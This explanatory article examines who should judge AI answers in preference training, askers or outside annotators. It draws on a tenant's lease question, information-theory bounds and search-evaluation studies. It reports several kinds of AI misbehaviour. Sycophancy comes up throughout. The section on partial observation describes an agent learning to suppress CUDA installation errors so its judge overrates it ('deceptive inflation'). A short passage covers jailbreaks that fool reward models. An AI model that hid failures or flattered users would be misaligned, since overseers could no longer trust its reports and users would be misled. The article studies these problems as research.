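# The asking user as judge of an AI answer: knowledge of intent and outcome against limits of verification and a liking for agreement

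## Who judges an answer, and what each judge can know

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is built on a large language model, a program that learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Predicting text well isn't enough to make a good assistant, so developers train the model further. Part of that training relies on someone reading an answer, or several answers to the same request, and judging how good they are. Developers also use these judgments to test a model and decide whether to release it.

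An AI answer's judge may be the asker, who made the request for a need of their own, or an outside annotator, usually a paid worker, who judges answers to other people's requests. The asker knows what they meant and may find out whether the answer worked, while the annotator has to guess at both. But askers often cannot check whether an answer is correct, and they may reward an answer for agreeing with them.

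### How a verdict becomes training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to train a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and called the result InstructGPT.

They began by having contractors write example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, on those rankings. A reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would pick:

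P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the request and r is the score. Equal scores mean even odds, and if A leads by one point, a labeller would choose A about 73% of the time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 such pairs, so ranking is an efficient way to gather comparisons.

In the last step, the assistant wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored them in place of human labellers. An algorithm adjusted the assistant to favour higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that had learned by imitation.

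Each comparison gives the reward model only the request, the answer somebody preferred and the answer they rejected. It doesn't include who chose, what they knew or why they chose. If a labeller misread the request, the resulting preference enters the data like any other, and the reward model extends the error to requests that nobody has judged.

Laboratories now mix many kinds of data. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning, synthetic data from other models, chats that users reported through thumbs and feedback buttons, and chats that users otherwise allowed the company to use. Anthropic does not give the proportions in it or say whose preferences the data records.

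### A tenant's question

Suppose a tenant types: "How do I get out of my lease early?"

The tenant knows things that the question leaves out. They have taken a job in another city, they know where the flat is and so which law applies, and they would pay a month's rent to leave by March. In a few weeks they will also know whether the landlord gave in. But they have never read the tenancy statute and could not tell a correct account of it from a wrong one. And after a winter of arguing over a broken boiler, they would very much like to hear that they are in the right.

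Suppose an AI gives the tenant two answers. In the first, it suggests offering the landlord a fee, proposing a replacement tenant and getting any agreement in writing. In the second, it says that a landlord who neglects repairs has already broken the lease, so the tenant may leave and owe nothing. The second answer is more pleasant to read, but whether it is correct depends on the law where the flat is.

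The case contains four claims about users who judge answers to their own questions: they know what they intended, they learn the outcome, they often cannot verify the answer, and they like agreement. In a formal model, knowing the intent and outcome makes a user's verdict more accurate, while weak verification and a liking for agreement add error. The liking for agreement matters because it could teach a model sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

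None of the four holds for every asker. A housing lawyer can check an answer against the statute. A programmer can run the code and see within a minute whether it works, but someone who asks for a birthday poem may never see a meaningful outcome. Askers may not fully know even their own intent, since people sometimes discover what they wanted only when they see something else.

### Four judges

Research on web search has long treated the asker's judgment as the standard. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) reserve the term "gold" for labels from the person who had the need, and count any disagreement by another judge as an error. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, they collect most of these labels from people during their own searches. The asker's judgment is a sensible standard for whether a result is relevant to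 them, but less obviously the right one for whether a paragraph about tenancy law is accurate.

A role-playing asker is a paid worker who writes or receives a request, chats with the system and rates it, without having the need behind the request. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, used 1,920 conversations of this kind. Participants were given an emotion and a description of a situation, acted it out over six turns with a chatbot, and then rated the chatbot for empathy, politeness and other qualities. Svikhnushina and Pu call these participants first-party judges, which is partly accurate, because they took part in the conversation and knew what they were trying to say. But their intent was assigned to them. A worker playing a tenant has no landlord, will never learn an outcome, and has no past grievances to influence the rating.

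An outside annotator has only the text to judge from. For InstructGPT, the best-known example, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and asked them to do their best to infer the intent of the user who wrote each prompt, skipping prompts where the task was very unclear. In its written guidance for the final evaluations, OpenAI counted it as helpful to answer "the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", but also warned contractors against assuming context that the request did not supply. For borderline cases, it told them to choose the answer they themselves would rather receive from a customer assistant.

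The labellers had little to go on, since half of the test prompts ran to 49 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or a piece of one). They marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, but the true share of misread requests could be higher because that figure covers only the doubts they noticed. A labeller who confidently misreads the tenant's question as a request about subletting would not mark it as unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what a user intended may differ from what a labeller thought the user intended.

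Labellers also did not know the outcome of an answer and could not see the setting in which anyone would read it. For a time OpenAI had them judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", but it dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output.

The paper's agreement figures measure consistency among labellers who had not written the prompts, and who could agree with each other because they shared a misreading. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed about 77% of the time, which are respectable rates for such a varied task. The headline result, that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, has the same limit, because the customers who had written the prompts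 did not make the choice.

Still, an outsider can see much of what makes an answer good or bad just by reading it. If a request asks for two paragraphs and the answer has five, anyone can mark it down, and InstructGPT did improve at following explicit constraints of that kind. Outsiders are probably at the greatest disadvantage when the request is short and the user's circumstances matter, as with the lease.

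An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares answers. In one example that Anthropic (2026) describes on its Transparency Hub, a Claude model grades another's answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests, checking whether requests from opposing sides get equally good treatment. An AI judge may well have learned more tenancy law than the tenant or the annotator, but it has no information about the new job or the month's rent unless somebody includes it in the prompt.

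An experiment by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suggests that this ignorance leads to worse judgments. They took answers from real chats in which the user had complained, and had a model revise each answer twice, once with the complaint in view and once without. They then selected the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. An AI judge comparing the two revisions chose the fixed one in just 34% of these cases when the revising model was large and 54% when it was small. (The judge could also declare a tie, so 50% is not the chance level.) The result needs some caution because another AI check decided what counted as "fixed", and on real chats its decisions matched human ones only weakly, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

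### "Does this suit me?" and "Is this true?"

A single verdict on the lease answer mixes two questions. The tenant is the authority on whether the answer suits them, meaning whether it fits their city, budget and deadline and is something they could bring themselves to do. They have no special standing to judge whether its statements about the law are true.

Even after learning the outcome, the user may still not know whether the answer was correct. The landlord might give in because the tenant confidently quoted a statute that did not apply, in which case a false answer worked. Or the landlord might refuse out of stubbornness even though the answer had the law right.

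OpenAI had its labellers put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, they could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in "high stakes" domains such as legal advice. So an evaluator should have put accuracy ahead of usefulness for the tenant's question.

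The evaluator may not be able to judge accuracy, since being an outsider does not give someone knowledge of the law. OpenAI implicitly admitted this limit when it generally told labellers to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. But an outsider has no personal stake in the boiler and can take time to look things up, if someone pays for it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes scoring answers during reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals, including separate signals for whether answers are correct and whether users like them. This separation helps only to the extent that the correctness signal comes from a judge who can tell whether an answer is correct.

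### The forms an asker's verdict takes

Askers rarely fill in a rating form. Developers instead get a few indirect signs from them, which differ in how much they reveal about what the asker knows.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give the least information. A thumbs-down from the tenant could mean that the answer dealt with the wrong country, was too long, or didn't blame the landlord. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but also warns that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

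Sometimes the assistant shows the user two answers and asks which is better. The choice provides the kind of comparison used to train a reward model, and the user doesn't have to decide whether an answer deserves a thumbs up or a thumbs down. But it doesn't show whether either answer was good, since both could, for example, misstate a statute.

Written replies carry more information, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort the negative ones into four categories: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out a fault and correcting it, pointing out a fault without correcting it, and asking for clarification. Praise is a fifth category. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched 109 real conversations turn by turn for feedback and found that a few messages fit more than one category. One message, for example, praised the answer and then asked the model to continue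 from step 17.

A user's correction can supply the information that an outside annotator lacks. When a tenant writes "I'm in Scotland, not England", the assistant learns which law applies. But a message of the same form, such as "No, the landlord broke the lease first", could be a mistaken objection to a correct answer.

Corrections can also mislead a model in training, because some apply only to the user who made them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and explains only afterwards that it should be vegan. The user is right about their own dinner, but a model that learned to make all pasta vegan would serve the next person badly. When the researchers had an AI model filter real feedback for points that should apply to anyone asking the same question, it kept 47.9%. A human reviewer checked a sample of 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86%.

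Rephrasing is harder to interpret. If the tenant then asks, "How do I end a fixed-term tenancy six months early because of a new job?", the first answer may have missed the point, or the tenant may have learned from it how to phrase the question.

What the asker does with an answer can also show how they judged it. OpenAI looks at usage patterns, along with thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, when it tests a new model on a small number of users. A tenant who copies the suggested letter and sends it has taken a risk on the answer, which clicking a thumb doesn't require. A tenant who closes the window may have got what they needed or given up, and the log looks the same either way.

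Nearly all of these traces date from the first minutes after the answer appears, before the tenant knows anything about the outcome. When the landlord replies weeks later, the tenant may learn that the answer they liked has cost them their deposit, but the thumbs-up stays in the data unless someone asks them again.

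## The argument and its limits as a simple model

The main argument for letting askers judge answers is that some of what makes an answer good for them isn't in the text of the request, which is all an outside annotator has. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, expresses this as a precise limit on how well the annotator can judge.

### What the text can reveal about intent

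Write θ (the Greek letter theta) for the asker's intent, x for everything on the annotator's screen, meaning the request and the answers to it, and J for the annotator's verdict. Then:

I(θ; J) ≤ I(θ; x)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. I(θ; x) is the amount of information about the asker's intent in the text, and I(θ; J) is the amount in the annotator's verdict. The verdict can contain no more information about the intent than the text does.

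The limit is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of an information theory course at Duke University, sums the theorem up as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". It applies when the three quantities form a chain, θ → x → J: the intent shapes the text, the text shapes the verdict, and there is no other route from intent to verdict. The proof is short. What the text and the verdict together reveal about the intent splits up in two ways:

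I(θ; x, J) = I(θ; x) + I(θ; J | x)

I(θ; x, J) = I(θ; J) + I(θ; x | J)

The upright bar means "given", so I(θ; J | x) is the information about intent that the verdict adds for someone who has already read the text. If intent can affect the verdict only through the text, this term is zero. The term I(θ; x | J) cannot be negative, so setting the two lines equal gives the limit.

Suppose that 70% of the people who type "How do I get out of my lease early?" want to negotiate an exit, while 30% want to know whether they have a legal right to leave without paying. Because they all type the same words, reading the request doesn't reduce the annotator's uncertainty about which kind of asker this is, which stays at 0.88 bits. Fano's inequality, which Xie covers in the same lecture, converts the remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate, here 30%. The annotator can do no better than assume that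 everyone wants to negotiate.

Diligence doesn't lower that figure. It does help with the law, because an annotator can open the tenancy statute, a source of information about the answer's correctness that doesn't pass through the text on the screen. The chain then breaks, and the limit no longer applies. But no statute or search engine records that this particular tenant has taken a job in another city. A housing lawyer working as the annotator may have a better idea of what tenants usually want, but still cannot tell which kind of tenant wrote the request.

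A longer x does help. If the tenant adds a sentence about the new job, or the developer shows the annotator the earlier part of the chat, the text reveals more and the ceiling rises. Search researchers have done this for decades. Thomas and colleagues used a test collection in which the people who made up the queries also wrote down what they meant. The person who made up the query "hubble telescope achievements" noted that they wanted scientific achievements, so a page only about the telescope's shortcomings and repairs doesn't count. A stranger who saw only the three-word query might well have accepted a page about a successful repair.

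The inequality limits how much an annotator's verdict can reveal about the asker's intent, but it sets no minimum for how much the asker's own verdict reveals. An asker who clicks thumbs up or down without reading to the end may reveal less about their intent than a careful stranger would have inferred. When the text already makes the intent plain, as in a request to translate a sentence into French, the limit is high and the annotator misses very little.

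### Pooling many verdicts

Individual judges' errors about intent often don't cancel out, even across the thousands of verdicts a reward model learns from. A hundred annotators who read the same ambiguous request still have only that request to go on, so the inequality holds for their combined verdicts as it does for one.

Thomas and colleagues give an example from web search. Some people type the name of a website because they want to go there. If the workers who label search results don't recognise such queries, they will not give the search engine credit for returning the site, and buying more labels from the same workers will not help. The usual remedy is training, and Google, for instance, has more than 170 pages of guidelines for its raters. Such training weakens the case for the asker a little, since a developer who has learned what most askers want can teach it to outsiders.

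Askers' own votes correct the same error directly. In the lease example, 70% of askers want to negotiate. Suppose that annotators guess this reading only 40% of the time, and that every judge picks the answer that fits the reading they have in mind. A reward model trained on the annotators' votes learns that the answer about negotiating wins 40% of its comparisons with the answer about legal rights, so it scores the negotiating answer about 0.4 points lower. A model trained on the askers' votes learns that the negotiating answer wins 70% of the time and scores it about 0.85 points higher. An assistant that always gives the higher-scoring answer would suit 30% of askers if the model were trained on annotators' votes, and 70% if it were trained on askers' votes.

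That is a big improvement, but the remaining 30% of askers gain nothing from having voted. They knew what they wanted and voted for it, and the assistant still gives them advice on bargaining with a landlord. The reward model cannot treat them differently because their requests look exactly like everyone else's. Their votes changed the average, but the assistant can act on what each of them wants only if they write it in the request or the assistant asks.

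Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed what kind of average this is. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's verdict but does not reach the reward model. The judge's intent is hidden context, and so are their income, their mood and the instructions they worked under. They proved that the standard way of training a reward model, given unlimited data and with every pair of answers equally likely to come up for comparison, ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. For an answer a among a set of N possible answers, it is:

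BC(a) = (1/N) × the sum, over every answer b, of P(a preferred to b)

An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison. It does not measure how much each win mattered to the person who voted.

Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students in the United States with college admissions. The company trains it on feedback from its own customers, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, even though all the feedback comes from the users who asked the questions and none of them has made a mistake. Most customers get a slightly better chatbot, but the poorer ones lose information they needed to work out how to pay for college.

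Something similar can happen to the most sensible reply to an ambiguous question. Suppose a third answer to the lease request covers both negotiation and legal rights but is longer. The table shows invented values, out of ten, for each kind of asker.

| | Answer on negotiating | Answer on legal rights | Answer covering both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to askers who want to negotiate (70%) | 10 | 0 | 8 |
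| Value to askers who want their rights (30%) | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Average value | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Share of comparisons won against the other two | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The answer covering both readings has the highest average value and leaves no asker without useful help. But a reward model trained on these askers' choices ranks the negotiating answer first, because that narrower answer is slightly better for seven askers in ten. So askers who are honest and know exactly what they meant could still train an assistant to stop covering more than one reading of a question.

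Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the problem goes away if hidden context adds random noise to each answer's value, with the noise independent from answer to answer and drawn from the same distribution. The learned ranking then matches the ranking by average value. A judge's passing lapses of attention might fit that description, but intent doesn't, because the same intent makes one answer more valuable and another less. For the general case, they proved that no method that receives only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even from unlimited data. They don't assume that average value is always the right target, however, and point out that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

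They offer a partial remedy called distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of the standard single number. They tested it on Anthropic data in which judges had compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion applied. On either kind of data alone, one version of the method attributed at least 77% of the variation in scores to differences visible in the text. On the mixture, the figure fell to 53%, which suggests that something not visible in the text was affecting the verdicts.

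Using the ranges also made the reward model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the jailbreaks tested. A distributional one that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so for 13%, and was only about two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness.

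In the lease example, a developer could tell from a wide range of scores on the negotiating answer that askers disagree about it. That might be a good reason for the assistant to ask the user a question first, but the scores still would not show which kind of asker the user is.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Hidden context is information that judges have but the reward model doesn't. Judges also can't see everything themselves, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models how this affects training.

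In Lang and colleagues' model, an AI carries out a task and the judge sees only part of the result. The judge forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever attempt seems better given that belief. The training method then treats the verdict as if the judge had seen everything. Let G be the true value of what the AI did, and G_obs the average value over everything the judge thinks may have happened. They show that if what the judge sees depends in a fixed way on what happened, training on unlimited comparisons learns G_obs instead of G, and so produces the AI that looks best to the judge.

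Take the answer telling the tenant that the landlord's neglect of the boiler has already ended the lease. Suppose it is worth 5 points to the tenant if the law is as stated and −5 if it isn't, and the tenant thinks it 80% likely to be right. It then looks worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points. If the advice to offer the landlord a fee is worth a dependable 2 points, the boiler answer leads by one, and under the usual formula the tenant picks it about 73% of the time. If the law is in fact otherwise, the tenant has overestimated the boiler answer by 8 points, and the reward model takes over the overestimate. (The numbers are again invented.)

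A tenant who cares only about getting out of the lease cheaply would make the same choice, given the same mistaken belief about the law. Sycophancy can therefore arise from ignorance alone, and any liking for agreement that askers have adds to it.

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running calculations on its graphics chips, and the judge sees only the log. If the CUDA installation fails, an error message normally appears in the log, but the agent can add a command that suppresses it. A judge who finds nothing about CUDA cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. Unless the judge is suspicious enough of a log that doesn't mention CUDA, the agent gets a better rating by hiding the error than by showing it. In one simulation, standard training taught the agent to hide its errors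 even though the judge thought the two explanations equally likely.

Lang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive inflation": the AI appears to perform better because it leads the judge to overestimate its performance by more. A very suspicious judge causes a different problem, which they call "overjustification". In another of their examples, an agent installs NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and by default the log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. A judge who distrusts silence teaches the agent to print a long record of every step, although the judge would prefer not to read one. A tenant who trusted nothing without a citation might likewise get two pages of case law in reply to a simple question. Lang and colleagues prove that when this kind of training settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't, the AI must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or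 both.

The argument is meant to cover ChatGPT users, among other judges. ChatGPT may read several web pages before it replies, but a user who gives the reply a thumbs up or down sees only the reply. A developer could pay an annotator to spend an hour reading those pages. Under this simple model, an outside annotator therefore has the advantage over the user when the hidden part is something a person can check.

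But annotators also lack information, because they can't see the tenant's life. They form a belief about what the tenant needs, and training on their verdicts favours answers that look helpful to a stranger. They may rate advice highly if it sounds balanced and thorough, even when it is no use to a tenant who has to be in another city by March.

A developer who knew exactly what judges could see and what they believed about the rest could try to correct for what they couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated cases, and in three of them the correction led the AI to the best behaviour where standard training had not. In the fourth, the AI still hid errors. A successful installation there produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so the judge's verdicts reflect only an average of the two outcomes, and no amount of feedback can separate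 their values. Similarly, if tenants cannot tell a true account of tenancy law from a confident false one, a developer could not learn how much worse the false one is from any number of their verdicts.

### Weighing the two in a worked example

A small example with invented figures can show how the asker's knowledge of intent trades off against the asker's blind spots. Real figures come from comparisons of searchers with outside assessors and from experiments on flattery, and they vary a lot with the task.

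Suppose judges face two kinds of comparison. In some, the better answer is the one that fits what the asker meant. In the rest, one answer agrees with a false belief the asker holds, and the better answer is the one that doesn't.

| | Askers choose the better answer | Outsiders choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison turns on intent | 95% | 65% |
| One answer flatters a false belief | 45% | 80% |

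Let q be the share of comparisons that turn on intent. Overall accuracy is then:

Askers: 0.95q + 0.45(1 − q) = 0.45 + 0.50q

Outsiders: 0.65q + 0.80(1 − q) = 0.80 − 0.15q

Askers and outsiders are equally accurate, both right 72% of the time, when q is about 0.54. Askers do better when q is higher, meaning more of the comparisons are about intent, and outsiders do better when it is lower. Which judge is better overall therefore depends partly on what people use assistants for. Askers could be the better judges for a service that suggests birthday presents, and outsiders for one that answers medical questions.

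Although the two judges tie overall, they also make very different kinds of mistake. If a developer could send every comparison about intent to the asker and every comparison involving flattery to an outsider, accuracy would rise from 72% to 88%. Sorting them perfectly would be hard, because recognising that an answer flatters a false belief requires knowing that the belief is false. But even if one comparison in five went to the wrong judge, accuracy would still rise to about 82%.

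Giving the judges more information works about as well as choosing between them. Suppose askers write a short note about what they want, and it raises outsiders' accuracy on comparisons about intent from 65% to 85%. With the same mix of comparisons, outsiders alone would then be right 83% of the time. Askers would also reach 83% if a fact-check raised their accuracy on the flattering comparisons from 45% to 70%.

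More judges of the same kind would be a poor substitute. If 101 askers share the false belief, and each votes independently with a 45% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. With 1,001 askers, it is right less than 0.1% of the time. Voting cancels people's random errors (noise) but not the errors they share (bias), so when each judge is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely. A developer who looked only at the vote would see a clear result from a large sample and might mistake it for good evidence.

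Outsiders share errors about intent, just as misinformed askers share errors about facts. On comparisons about intent, each outsider is right 65% of the time, and if their errors were independent, a majority of 101 would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But they all read the same request. If its wording leads most readers to the wrong interpretation, the majority vote will be wrong too, and by the information limit no vote can do better than the best guess based on the text.

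The least realistic part of the example is its division of comparisons into two separate kinds. The tenant's choice involves both, so sending the whole comparison to one judge loses what the other knows. A developer would do better to ask the tenant which answer would be useful and a lawyer which one gets the law right.

### Whether askers know what they want

The argument so far treats θ as fixed, something the asker knows and others have to guess. Information scientists have long doubted this. Nicholas Belkin's hypothesis of the "anomalous state of knowledge" is that people look for information because they notice that something is missing or doesn't fit in what they know about a topic. They generally cannot specify what would fix the problem, because that would take the knowledge they lack. The tenant, for example, cannot ask whether their lease has a break clause, a term in some leases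 that lets a tenant leave early, if they have never heard of one.

This weakens the case that askers can simply write their intent down more than it weakens the case that they should judge the answer. People often recognise what they need when they see it, even if they couldn't have described it. A tenant who reads about break clauses may realise at once that this is what they needed to know. Their verdict can then reveal something about their intent that even a carefully worded request could not have contained.

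Seeing answers can change what people want from them, which is a problem for recognition. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products on language models judge how well a model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs as good or bad and wrote criteria, such as "no hashtags", which the researchers' software turned into automatic checks. They could write the criteria before or after they started marking.

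Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them had at first marked an output as bad if any extracted entity wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had "#Nike", said "it's hard to know until you see it". People need criteria to judge outputs but also discover their criteria by judging, and Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes "criteria drift".

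The participants may have relaxed the rule about proper nouns because they had set it too strictly and learned what they really needed. Or they may have still needed clean lists but lowered their standard to what the model could manage. In the second case, the standard depends on the quality of the output it is supposed to measure, and a model could earn better marks just by being consistently mediocre. The study can't show which explanation is right, because nobody used the extracted names for anything afterwards.

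Drift also affects what a stored verdict means. Several participants went back to change earlier grades, which is possible in a grading tool but rare in a chat. One twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. The number of answers a judge has already seen is hidden context, in Siththaranjan and colleagues' terms. The same person can judge the same kind of answer by different standards at different times, and the reward model receives both verdicts without any sign of the change.

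These results may not carry over directly to people with questions of their own. The sample was very small, and the researchers supplied the task because the participants' own work might have involved confidential data. This made them closer to role-playing askers than to real ones, and people with no need of their own may have vaguer criteria. The participants were also setting standards for a system that would process many tweets, where rules matter more than they do for a single answer. On the other hand, they were professionals who think about evaluation for a living, and five of the nine still sounded unsure, saying things like "I guess" while they marked.

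"Intent" covers both the asker's circumstances and what they want to achieve. The tenant knows their circumstances, such as the city, the deadline and the month's rent they are willing to pay, and reading about break clauses doesn't change them. But what the tenant wants to achieve can change as they read. They may start out wanting to leave as cheaply as possible, then see what a dispute would involve and decide they would rather pay more to avoid one. An outsider is at a disadvantage on both, but only the circumstances behave like the fixed θ of the inequality. Because the tenant's goals can change, their verdict on the first answer may be out of date by the time they have read another.

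## Searchers compared with outside assessors

Search companies had to decide who should judge their results long before anyone could compare users with outsiders as judges of chatbot answers. They usually pay outside annotators, whom search researchers call assessors, to judge results for queries from their logs.

### Owners and strangers at Google

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, compared people's judgments of search results for their own queries with strangers' judgments for the same queries. Over 19 weeks, they repeatedly invited a large pool of paid assessors in the United States to look through their Google search history and submit one query made for personal reasons. They collected 23,530 queries this way.

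Over the next seven weeks they ran six experiments on subsets of 4,420 to 5,000 queries. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors picked at random from the same pool. The screen didn't show whose query it was, so owners could recognise their own only from memory. The assessors saw two lists of ten results side by side and chose the one they would prefer if they had made the query, or said they had no preference.

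In five of the experiments, Chouldechova and Mease built the lists so that one would be better on average. They relied on the principle that Google's own order is, on average, better than any rearrangement of it.

| | Better list | Worse list | Did owners do significantly better? | Owners needed | Outsiders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's first result, then its 12th to 20th | Google's first result, then its 42nd to 50th | Yes | 19 | 24 |
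| 2 | Google's top ten | The top ten with two high results and two low ones swapped | Yes | 191 | 322 |
| 3 | Google's top ten | The 11th and 12th results inserted in second and third place | No | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | Google's first result, then its 12th to 20th | The same list with the 21st result inserted in fifth place | No | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| 5 | Google's top ten | The top ten for the query without its third word | Yes | 24 | 43 |

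The last two columns give the smallest number of assessors needed to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the better list was better.

Owners preferred the better list more strongly than outsiders did in all five experiments, though the gap was not significant in the two that inserted lower-ranked results. When the worse list came from far down Google's ranking, owners chose the wrong list about as often as outsiders but less often had no preference. When it came from a query with a missing word, owners chose the wrong list less often. For example, "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" became "Chase Freedom double warranty". The owner probably knew whether the missing word mattered, while an outsider had to guess.

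### Why a small gap saves so many assessors

Chouldechova and Mease scored a choice of the better list as +1, no preference as 0 and a choice of the worse list as −1. The gap between the owners' average score and the outsiders' ranged from 0.003 to 0.049. Moving just two or three verdicts in every hundred from the worse list to the better one would produce even the largest gap. Yet in the missing-word experiment, 24 owners could replace 43 outsiders.

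The saving comes from the way averages become more reliable as assessors are added. To show that an average score is above zero, the number of assessors n has to satisfy:

n > (1.96 × s / m)²

Here m is the average score and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the verdicts vary. Because the formula squares m, a small increase in m changes n a lot when m is close to zero.

Suppose 30% of outsiders choose the better list, 20% choose the worse one and the rest have no preference. Their average score is 0.10, and it takes 189 of them to show that the better list is better. If 32% of owners choose the better list and 18% the worse one, their average is 0.14 and 95 of them are enough. But if the lists differ so much that outsiders average 0.40, the same gap of 0.04 reduces the number only from 13 to 11. (These percentages are invented.)

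A company could also hire more outsiders. In all five of these experiments, outsiders on average preferred the better list, so a large enough group would have reached the right conclusion. Their disadvantage behaved like random error rather than bias, and replacing one owner would have taken at most about 1.8 outsiders.

The sixth experiment, which tested a real change Google was investigating to its search algorithm, had a different result. Earlier human assessors had rated the change fairly negatively, but Google's measurements of live traffic from ordinary users were much closer to neutral. In the experiment, outsiders again disliked the change while owners were roughly neutral, and the difference was significant. Recruiting more outsiders would have made Google more confident in their negative rating without bringing it closer to the owners' rating.

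This experiment favours the asker most, but it is also the hardest to assess. Chouldechova and Mease didn't disclose what the change was or show the traffic data, and they acknowledged that they couldn't make the argument convincing without them. Neutral traffic also doesn't prove the outsiders wrong, since users might not notice that their results have become slightly worse.

### How far the Google result goes

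The owners were paid assessors who chose which queries to share. Chouldechova and Mease asked them to leave out anything highly personal or confidential, so searches about matters such as a dispute with a landlord might well be underrepresented. The queries also had about half as many spelling errors as a random sample from Google's US logs. Some were months old by the time of the experiments, and owners who had forgotten what they wanted had little advantage over strangers. Between 45% and 61% of the queries, depending on the experiment, were left out of the analysis because the owner, or all five outsiders, hadn't completed the task.

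Using Google's ranking to define the better list could have hidden some of the owners' advantage, because an owner with an unusual need who sensibly preferred the other list was counted as wrong. It could also have exaggerated the advantage, because owners had already searched Google for the same words and might have favoured a list that looked familiar. Chouldechova and Mease designed the comparison of results 12 to 20 with results 42 to 50 to rule this out, since neither list looked much like Google's first page. Owners still did significantly better in this comparison, which suggests that familiarity wasn't the whole explanation.

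Knowledge of the subject may explain part of the gap, since people who search for their own reasons usually know more about the topic than a random stranger does. Chouldechova and Mease cite work by Kinney and colleagues on programming and biomedical queries, in which assessors without expertise paid too much attention to whether a page prominently featured the query's keywords. An outside expert might catch some of what an outsider without expertise misses.

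None of the experiments tested whether searchers could tell accurate pages from inaccurate ones. The assessors said which list they would prefer, a judgment about what suits the searcher.

Chouldechova and Mease expected query owners' advantage to grow as search engines tailored results to a user's location and history, and thought outsiders' judgments might eventually become useless for many experiments. But they also found it hard to use owners as judges. A company can't track down the people behind the queries in its logs, and when a volunteer leaves a long-running study, their queries no longer have an owner.

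### Different labels, same ranking

Researchers who compare whole search systems have found that the choice of assessor makes surprisingly little difference. Much of their work uses test collections, which are fixed sets of documents and queries with labels showing which documents are relevant to each query. The best known come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by NIST, the US standards agency. TREC's assessors make up search topics, write down what they are looking for and label the documents that competing systems return.

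*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested how using someone else's labels affected the ranking of systems. According to NIST's slides on the experiment, each topic in one collection had a primary assessor and two secondary ones. The assessors disagreed a lot. A common measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents both assessors call relevant divided by the number at least one does. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the experiment on newer data, puts the overlap in Voorhees's data at around 0.4.

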